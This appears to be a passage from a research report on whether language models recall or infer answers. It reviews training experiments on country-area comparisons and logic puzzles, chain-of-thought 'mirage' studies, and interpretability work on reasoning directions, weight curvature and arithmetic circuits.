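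The researchers trained 163-million-parameter models on two passes over about a billion tokens. Models this small did not learn to compare countries' areas from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in sentences that stated which of two countries had the larger total area. With the right amount of these sentences, the models first chose the country mentioned more often, then favored whichever country was in a particular position in the question, and finally chose the larger country.

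| Share of task sentences | Frequency phase | Position phase | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Early | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Early | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Early | Short | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Early | None | Within the first 1,000 steps |

*Phases in about 7,560 steps of training, from Chan and colleagues.*

The frequency phase was strongest at step 200, the first measurement, and had faded by step 1,000, regardless of the share of task sentences. But that share determined whether the model learned the comparison at all, perhaps partly because a larger share covers more pairs of countries. If a sentence takes about 20 tokens, the 0.01 percent mixture contains about 5,000 sentences for 23,220 pairs, so most pairs never appear. The 1 percent mixture contains about 500,000 sentences, or more than 20 per pair on average, which would let a model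 memorize the answers.

Chan and colleagues tested for memorized answers by leaving 4,644 pairs out of the 1 percent mixture. Area became about as important for those pairs as for the others, so the model had not simply stored an answer for each pair. It may have compared ranks rather than areas in square kilometers, because sentences about other pairs could have taught it a rank for each country. Comparing two recalled ranks would still be inference, since it gives the right answer for a new pair.

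### Making the names equally common

The researchers then changed how evenly the training text mentioned the countries. The most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least common in the ordinary mixture, and 11 times as often in the most even one. The frequency phase was strong whenever the ordinary text had its natural, roughly Zipfian distribution. It became much weaker when the researchers evened out that text, and nearly disappeared when they also evened out the task sentences. With both evened out, the correct comparison appeared earliest and became most important.

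This experiment shows that the training data caused the link between frequency and answers, which studies of natural corpora could report only as a correlation. However, evening out the mentions also changed the topics, because the researchers had to choose different documents, with less about United States politics and more about small countries. When the task was to compare people's birth years, the distribution in the task sentences mattered more, perhaps because ordinary text mentions individual people much less often than countries.

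Under the natural distribution, the small models never completely lost their preference for frequent names. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name. France and Brazil would therefore remain a relatively hard pair even for a model that had learned to compare areas.

### The same phases in OLMo 2

The researchers also examined saved versions of four OLMo 2 models trained on natural text without added task sentences. All four models learned frequency first and position second, but only the two larger ones went on to learn the comparison.

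| Model | Accuracy after 2,000 steps | Accuracy at the end | Correct comparison emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7 | 60.9 | Never |
| 7B | 66.8 | 64.7 | Never |
| 13B | 68.2 | 74.4 | After about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32B | 61.5 | 84.5 | After about 400 billion tokens |

*Percentage of country-area questions answered correctly, from Chan and colleagues.*

The two smaller models were more accurate after 2,000 steps than at the end of this stage of pretraining. They had probably switched from choosing the more frequently mentioned country to always choosing the same position, which is a worse shortcut. The accuracy scores alone would suggest instead that they had forgotten something. Always choosing the same position gives exactly 50 percent, because each pair appears in both orders. Choosing the more frequently mentioned country does better, because larger countries also tend to get more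 mentions.

Each of nine comparisons was asked in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller". At the earliest checkpoint, frequency was the most important term for the 32B model in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine "smaller" versions, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the answers cannot explain the pattern. By the end of training, the model chose the larger country in both orders for 78.1 percent of pairs and was wrong in both orders for 9.1 percent. For the rest, its answer depended on the order.

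Nobody retrained these larger models on data with different frequencies, so the evidence that the data caused their phases is indirect. But the small-model experiments did predict the order of the phases, which is a good reason to take those experiments seriously even though the models were small.

### Memorizing puzzles while learning to solve them

In the comparison task, a procedure replaced an early shortcut, but memorization and inference can also improve together. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

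In an invented example, Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". Whether or not Ann is telling the truth, one of them must be a knight and the other a knave. Ben's statement is false, so he is the knave and Ann is the knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", his statement is true, so he is the knight and Ann is the knave. A model that repeated its memorized answer to the first puzzle would get the second one wrong.

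The researchers used small changes like this to define a memorization score:

score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.5. A model that has memorized nothing can still score above zero. For example, a model with an independent 50 percent chance of solving each puzzle will score 0.25. The score on training puzzles is therefore informative mainly when compared with the score on new ones.

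Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people. Scores on the training puzzles reached about 0.5 with eight people and were generally higher than scores on new puzzles. The highest scores, about 0.8 for Llama, came from a version that swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. But a model can fail that version because it associates knights with honesty, without having memorized the puzzle.

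The fine-tuned models also improved on puzzles they had not seen, including ones with more or fewer people than the puzzles they were trained on. In the clearest case, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it only the final answers. It then solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve 1 in 256, and there are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so the model must have learned something close to a procedure.

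During training, the memorization score rose even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after a change. Both can happen because the score multiplies that share by the share of training puzzles the model solves. Suppose a model first solves 30 percent of its training puzzles and fails 80 percent of those after a change, for a score of 0.24. Later it solves 95 percent and fails 55 percent of those, for a score of 0.52. It has memorized more puzzles, but it also solves a larger share of the changed ones.

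Llama improved on new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the correct parts of each answer. This explanation is doubtful, because their method reversed an average of three roles in a five-person puzzle, leaving fewer correct than random guessing would. Llama may have learned something about the form of the task instead. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did improve when no more than half were wrong.

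These results are about how fine-tuning works rather than what current models can do. OpenAI's o1 already solved 86 percent of eight-person puzzles in 2024 without this fine-tuning.

### Why a model may need to memorize rare examples

In Feldman's theory, a system that labels examples may need to memorize some of the labels to be accurate. Feldman uses "memorize" in the counterfactual sense, meaning that the system would probably get an example's label wrong if it were trained without that example. In the theory, the need for memorization comes from a shortage of data about rare cases, not from errors in the labels.

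In the Zipfian example from the start of the report, failing to fit the 8,500 or so items that appear only once adds about 7 percentage points of error. Each of these items accounts for only about 1 in 120,000 future inputs on average, so failing to fit just one would hardly matter. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how well such results carry over to more typical datasets, and that memorizing many wrong labels can make a model worse.

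Feldman's argument covers rare items that come up again. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge extended the idea to new combinations of rare items. Their theory concerns linear models, in which the right answer is a sum of contributions from separate features.

Suppose a model has learned from many baskets of fruit that an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 3. One basket with an apple, a pear and a quince costs 9, so the quince must cost 4. Another with an apple and a medlar costs 7, so the medlar must cost 5. The model can now price a quince and a medlar together at 9, although it has seen each only once and never together. If the quince and medlar had appeared only together, the model could not have worked out their separate prices. The proof therefore relies on most training examples containing at most one rare feature. When the training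 answers contain random errors, the expected squared error on a new combination grows roughly in proportion to the number of rare features in it.

Zhou, Ma and Ge tested the idea on small image networks that had to add the values of three pictures. Most pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters, assigned values from 0 to 9, that each appeared exactly once in training. Each test question contained two of these characters. Some networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorization.

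| Network | Test loss with memorization | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes pictures separately, adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes pictures separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes pictures separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the pictures from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

*From Zhou, Ma and Ge. Lower is better.*

The first three networks behave like the mixed adder, which recalls the small parts and infers the total. The fourth also fitted its training data closely but failed on the new combinations, so memorization helps only if the network can use the memorized parts separately.

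The weight-decay comparison is less decisive because the penalty probably also made the first network worse at ordinary digits, which would also raise its test loss. The penalty raised the network's training loss from 0.0004 to 0.0245. If this loss is the mean squared error over about 32,000 examples, the ten rare characters could account for the whole rise only if the network's predictions were off by almost 9 on each.

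### The "mirage" experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that models cannot combine what they have learned. They trained models from scratch to transform strings of letters and to write the intermediate string before the answer. One operation, here called R, is the rot-13 cipher. Another, S, moves the first letter to the end. Applying R and then S turns GOLD into TBYQ and then BYQT.

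| Training combinations | Test combination | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100 | 0.01 |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100 | 0.01 |
| RS | SR | 0 | 100 |
| SR | RS | 0 | 100 |

*Percentages from Zhao and colleagues.*

In the last two rows, the models copied the familiar order of operations. They still got the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result. Applying S first gives OLDG and then BYQT. This is good evidence that a correct answer can follow a chain of thought that does not match the task.

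The first two rows are weaker evidence that models cannot combine known operations. In the first row's training data, S in first place was always followed by R. When the first instruction was S, a model could therefore get every training example right without reading the second. With so few operations, leaving out one combination is enough to make this shortcut always work in training. The researchers later added a third operation, but similar tests still allowed the same shortcut. Training on many combinations of, say, 20 operations would be a better test, because the model would have to read both instructions.

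The same problem occurs with string length. Models trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, often by adding or dropping letters to reach four. Models trained on a range of lengths did better.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that limits how large the test error can be:

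test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + a sampling term

B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a combination that never appears in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem's upper limit on the error is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B, so this limit adds no information about these cases. An upper limit also cannot show that a model will fail, so the evidence for the argument has to come from the experiments.

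Goedecke objected in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that the original experiments used a model too small to support conclusions about reasoning models, with about 600,000 parameters. A later version of the paper reporting those experiments includes models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The fine-tuned models got 8.5 and 0.01 percent of new combinations right, and neither succeeded with new operations.

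These additions address the simplest form of the objection, but fine-tuning a large model on a few fixed patterns until it scores 100 percent may teach it the same shortcut. Such fine-tuning also does not test how a general reasoning model responds to a new operation explained in words. In the cipher tests described earlier, o3-mini decoded more than 98 percent of words across all 25 shifts, most of which are uncommon.

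Goedecke also argued that the letter tasks involve computation rather than reasoning, because they never require the model to choose between approaches or revise a choice. This objection matters less for telling recall from inference, since applying a fixed procedure to new material is clearly inference. A third complaint, that the paper does not compare the models with people, is a fair response to its broad claims about genuine reasoning.

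### When learned steps combine

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion under stricter conditions. They show that a model's error on an unseen multi-step task is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of its errors on the individual steps. The multiple depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. In a simplified version, if each of five steps goes wrong 1 percent of the time, the whole chain fails at most 5 percent of the time.

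For this to work, the individual steps must resemble the training data, and the text written so far must contain everything the next step needs. In their experiments, models trained with written steps could handle longer and new combinations, and keeping track of the current state was crucial. The SS test does not meet the first condition because no training chain had applied S after S, so the two results are compatible.

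Good performance on single steps is often not enough for a model to perform sequences of steps well. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as inserting and deleting numbers in a list. Models trained on single operations improved little on sequences, while models trained on sequences usually improved on both. An early mistake in a sequence carries into every later step, and sequences produce intermediate states that training on single operations may not cover.

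Models trained on worked solutions did well on problem sizes they had seen but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning gave better results. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to predict fixed examples, so their results may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

### Making "chicken" a cue for reasoning

Training data can also determine whether a model starts to reason. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B before any reinforcement learning. It solved 42 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 78 percent when the researchers started its response with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay". A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 75 percent. That training had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

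In mid-training, a late stage of the model's training, 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "okay." To test whether this association gave the word its effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training data. They then repeated mid-training from the same starting point, with the same random seed and document order.

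| Cue | Original data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts with "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 |
| Prompt includes "Think duck duck goose" | 6 | 17 |
| Prompt includes "Think step by step" | 12 | 15 |

*Percentage of MATH-500 problems solved, from Wang and colleagues. The last two rows come from a separate edit that replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose".*

Before the first edit, starting with "Chicken" led the model to answer a factorization problem by inventing a different problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, the model solved the factorization problem, and "Chicken" worked almost as well as "Okay", which gave 38.3 percent. The edited model still used "chicken" normally in other contexts, so the word's meaning cannot explain its effect on reasoning.

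"Okay" still worked after the edit, probably because the model had already associated it with reasoning in earlier training. But the probability that the model would produce it after the opening punctuation fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. A model can keep an ability that it rarely uses without the right cue, so a low score does not always mean that the ability is missing.

The effect may depend on training data in which many reasoning examples start the same way. Wang and colleagues reproduced the result with SmolLM3-3B, whose data also contain synthetic reasoning examples, but none of the openings they tried worked for Llama 3.1 8B.

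The edits show how a model can recall when to start reasoning, but not whether the steps that follow come from recall or inference. MATH-500 is a public test, so some of its problems or close variants may have been in the training data. Researchers could repeat the experiment with newly written problems and search Olmo's public training data for similar solutions.

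## Looking for separate mechanisms inside the model

Controlled training can show that particular data changed a model's answers, but not how the network computes them. To study that, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces for every token. We can treat a list of 4,000 numbers as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers. For example, activations for French text might lie further along a certain direction than activations for English text.

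A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. An intervention changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. Interventions give stronger evidence because a network can carry information that has no effect on its answer. For example, a probe might read a question's length from the activations even if the length doesn't affect the answer. But if replacing the activations for "Texas" with those for "California" changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the answer must depend on those activations. Any large change can also damage a model, so a good experiment includes random changes of the same size for comparison.

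### A direction that separates two kinds of question

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first sorted questions into reasoning and recall. GSM8K and its translations counted as reasoning, while factual questions from PopQA and Chinese humanities exams counted as recall. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning), and the researchers split the questions at 0.5.

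They then took the activations h at the last token of each question, just before the model begins its answer, and calculated

r = average h on reasoning questions − average h on recall questions

Suppose h had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 2) for recall. The direction r would be (2, −1). The researchers strengthened this direction by replacing h with h + αr. With α = 0.5, a question at (2, 2) would move to (3, 1.5). A negative α would move it toward the recall questions instead.

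The direction separated the two groups in all four models. The researchers then moved reasoning questions further toward the reasoning side and recall questions further toward the recall side, using separate validation questions to choose how far to move them.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
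| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

*Percentage of correct answers before and after the intervention, from Hong and colleagues.*

The gains averaged 7.8 points on the two halves of MMLU-Pro but only 2.0 points on the other four collections. The main results also lack a comparison with random directions, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gains comes from this particular direction.

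When the researchers weakened the direction, accuracy fell more on the GSM-Symbolic variants than on GSM8K itself, and a slight weakening even improved GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and were partly answering from memory. That is possible, but Długosz and colleagues showed that the variants also contain larger numbers, so any disturbance to the model might reduce accuracy more on them.

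It is doubtful that the direction tracks recall itself, because the labels describe the questions rather than how the model answered them. A GSM8K problem is labeled as reasoning even if the model recalls the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. This shows that the activations reflect how much reasoning a question seems to need, which could be true even if the model recalled the answer. The same direction worked across languages and question formats, so it doesn't just mark multiple choice or English. It could still reflect subject matter, since the reasoning questions contain far more calculation.

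Another of their tests used 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Moving the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because every answer started out wrong and changing answers could not lower accuracy. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would get about 10 percent right.

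Later work gives more reasons for caution. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) studied probes for different kinds of reasoning rather than for recall, but its conclusion applies to any direction derived from differences between sets of questions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that strengthening three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science in five of six cases and left it unchanged in the other. According to the paper, even a gain would not have proved much, because adding simple words can raise scores on these tests. Starting a response with "Okay" had a similar effect on Olmo-3-7B. A direction that does affect reasoning may still change with further training, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) suggests about Hong and colleagues' result.

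A more direct approach would keep the type of question the same. Researchers could train a model on half of a set of knights-and-knaves puzzles, then look for a direction that separates the puzzles the model has seen from equally difficult new ones.

### Removing weights that few texts share

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for recall in a model's weights, the parameters that multiply the activations in each layer. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change. Influence functions also use curvature.

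A small change to the right weights will stop a model from reciting a memorized passage. But different passages depend on different weights, so when the curvature of the loss is averaged over many texts, it is lower for weights that matter to only one passage than for weights that matter to many. For example, a weight with a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others averages 0.1, while a weight with a curvature of 2 for all 1,000 averages 2.

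The researchers split each layer's weights into components that connect one input pattern to one output pattern. They estimated the curvature of each component as

curvature of component (i, j) = λᵢ × μⱼ

where μⱼ is how strongly input pattern j occurs across a sample of text, and λᵢ is how strongly the model's error responds to output pattern i. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the λ values are 3 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first already accounts for 60 percent, so the other three would go.

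They made this edit in three late layers of OLMo 2 7B, using about 20 million tokens to estimate the curvature.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
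| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| TriviaQA, with the relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

*Accuracy in percent, and the percentage of the original accuracy that remained, from Merullo and colleagues.*

The edit almost eliminated recitation and left most logic tasks intact. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, but general damage doesn't explain the pattern. A competing method called BalancedSubnet harmed text prediction by a similar amount, and the model still scored 61.0 percent on GSM8K.

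The loss in arithmetic seems to affect calculation more than planning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's solution matched the original's word for word up to the final sum, including the correct 80 and 160, but it then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

One explanation is that the model had memorized individual sums and the edit deleted them. Another is that it used a general procedure whose parts are rarely used on ordinary text. In the mixed adder, the entry for 6 + 9 is used only when those digits are added, but it helps solve sums the system has never seen. Like a memorized sum, such an entry would have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues accept that their results fit either explanation. Exact arithmetic may also tolerate less disturbance than other tasks, since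 even a slight imprecision in 260 gives a wrong answer.

The method's main weakness is that it measures how widely a set of weights is used across text, not whether those weights store memorized content. A general rule for a rare task could therefore look like memorization. To separate the two, researchers could estimate the curvature from thousands of arithmetic problems instead of general text. Weights that help with many sums would then have high curvature and survive the edit, while weights that store individual sums would not.

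The results for logic also call for caution. The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance. Merullo and colleagues' example of improved reasoning contains two mistakes. Given "False or not (True) and False", the edited model applied the operations in the wrong order and evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, but the mistakes canceled out and it gave the right answer, False.

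The edit affected rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy hardly changed on frequent relations, such as a country and its largest city, but it showed a relative drop of 78 percent on companies and their chief executives, one of the least frequent relations. The frequency ranking is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the pattern makes sense if common facts share weights with a lot of other text and rare facts depend on weights of their own.

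### One sum, traced from start to finish

Studies of how models add explain arithmetic in more detail. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* looked for the circuit that Llama 3 8B uses, meaning the smallest set of components that can do the task. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this shifted probability from the answer 158 to the answer 38, the component mattered. The circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on the arithmetic prompts, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough.

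Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8 and a third raises those of numbers below 165, only 158 gets a boost from all three. The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to such rules, each of which covers many arithmetic problems.

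Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to a single procedure. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward, and they propose that the models add by rotating. To add 36 and 59 on a circle with ten positions, for example, 36 is six tenths of the way around and 59 is nine tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to a position on such a circle would appear to follow a rule about last digits.

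The two paths that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, come from a trace of 36 + 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replaced parts of the network with 30 million features, which are units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then followed how one feature activates another:

1. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
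2. On the other path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two paths combine. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95.

The second path contains a stored fact, that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model can use this fact in any sum with those last digits, much as the mixed adder does. It can also use the fact in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a list of references, where the feature for this fact helped to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal's volumes are numbered from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

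That intervention is good evidence of inference from a recalled result, since the model has to select addition and then use the sum to produce a date. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

These traces show what can happen but don't measure how often. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases. Prompts that rely on a messier mixture of mechanisms may be the hardest to trace.

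### Two facts in one answer

The same researchers traced how the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

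This model therefore recalled two facts and joined them by inference. The trace also contained a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The swap shows that the path through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much the direct association normally contributes.

The order of the two steps matters because information passes through the layers only once for each token. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model in which strong evidence for the middle item, such as Texas, had built up by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose only after that. If a model identifies Texas too late, or in a form that later layers cannot use, it may fail even though it has stored both facts.

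*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found evidence of the second problem in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used 1,302 works whose authors the model could name. After the words "was written by", the author was among the model's ten most probable tokens for 78 percent of the works. They then looked for the author in phrases such as "The person who wrote [the work] died in", at the point where the second step needs it. The author was in the top ten there for at most 0.1 percent of works in any layer they checked.

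This reading method detects information only when it takes the form of a likely next word, so the model might have represented the author in another way. The intervention is more convincing. When the researchers inserted the model's own representation of the author, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 27 to 39 percent. The model could therefore use this information better when it was in a suitable form, though most answers were still wrong.

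Each fact also had to be repaired separately. Rewriting 120 facts of one kind raised accuracy on other facts of the same kind only from 54 to 56 percent. A general procedure for combining facts may therefore work only on facts the model has stored in a usable way.

### Does a rare input use a different mechanism?

Language models do not appear to use separate mechanisms for simple copying of common and rare words. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models random words in a pattern such as A B C D … A B C, where the next word should be D. The words came from four frequency bands in the Pile, matched for word length. Because the task was the same for common and rare words, this design largely avoids confounding word frequency with task difficulty.

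In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were only slightly bigger, and circuits from different bands shared only slightly fewer connections than circuits from the same band. Even two searches with words from the same band gave quite different circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 percent for circuits from different bands.

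The researchers then tested whether these differences affected the computation. They started with a core shared by all the bands and added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit. These connections helped with other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as with their own. The researchers also replaced the activations for a rare word with those for a common word, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94 percent of the time, and whether the two words came from the same band made almost no difference.

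A method that always reported one mechanism would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a test case with two. They trained small models to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and to recall an answer from a memorized table when given another. Copying depended on attention, which moves information between tokens, while recall depended on the feed-forward parts of the layers. Their method detected this separation in all six models where they had confirmed it. Connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

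Frequency did affect how well and how quickly the shared mechanism worked. The smallest model correctly copied 30 percent of words in the rarest band and 67 percent in the most common, while the larger models got at least 93 percent right in every band. In all five models, predictions settled later for rare words (about 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers) than for common words (61 to 72 percent). The researchers could not identify the cause.

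Other work suggests that models need some additional neurons to predict rare words. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) found that about 1 percent of the neurons in the final feed-forward layer had an exceptionally large effect on predictions of rare tokens, and found no such group for common tokens. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) found that these neurons were scattered rather than grouped into a module, and that attention did not send rare tokens to them in any special way. These findings are compatible with the copying results if the extra neurons assist a shared mechanism near the end of the network.

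The copying experiment covers little of the long tail. Each band spans a frequency range of about 3.5 to 1, so the most common words were at most about 150 times as frequent as the rarest. The researchers left an even rarer band out of the main comparison because it had too few suitable words. Copying also requires no stored facts. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that rare facts depend more on weights of their own, even if the model retrieves them in a similar way.

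The mechanism can fail almost completely on two-step questions about rare inputs. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on facts about a set of 100,000 people. For a held-out group, a model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but nearly always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend in a single question. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a similar failure in artificial data, where a standard model answered almost no two-step questions correctly when the item linking the two facts had never appeared in a two-step training example.

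Zhang and Chen then designed models that pass the linking item to the second step as if it were a token in the text. Two of three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when they trained the models to predict only the answer. When they trained the models on every token, as developers do with language models, accuracy rose and then declined, although the models still recalled both facts. A chain of thought also turns the linking item into a token, so a model that cannot give the friend's birthday directly may succeed if it first writes the friend's name.
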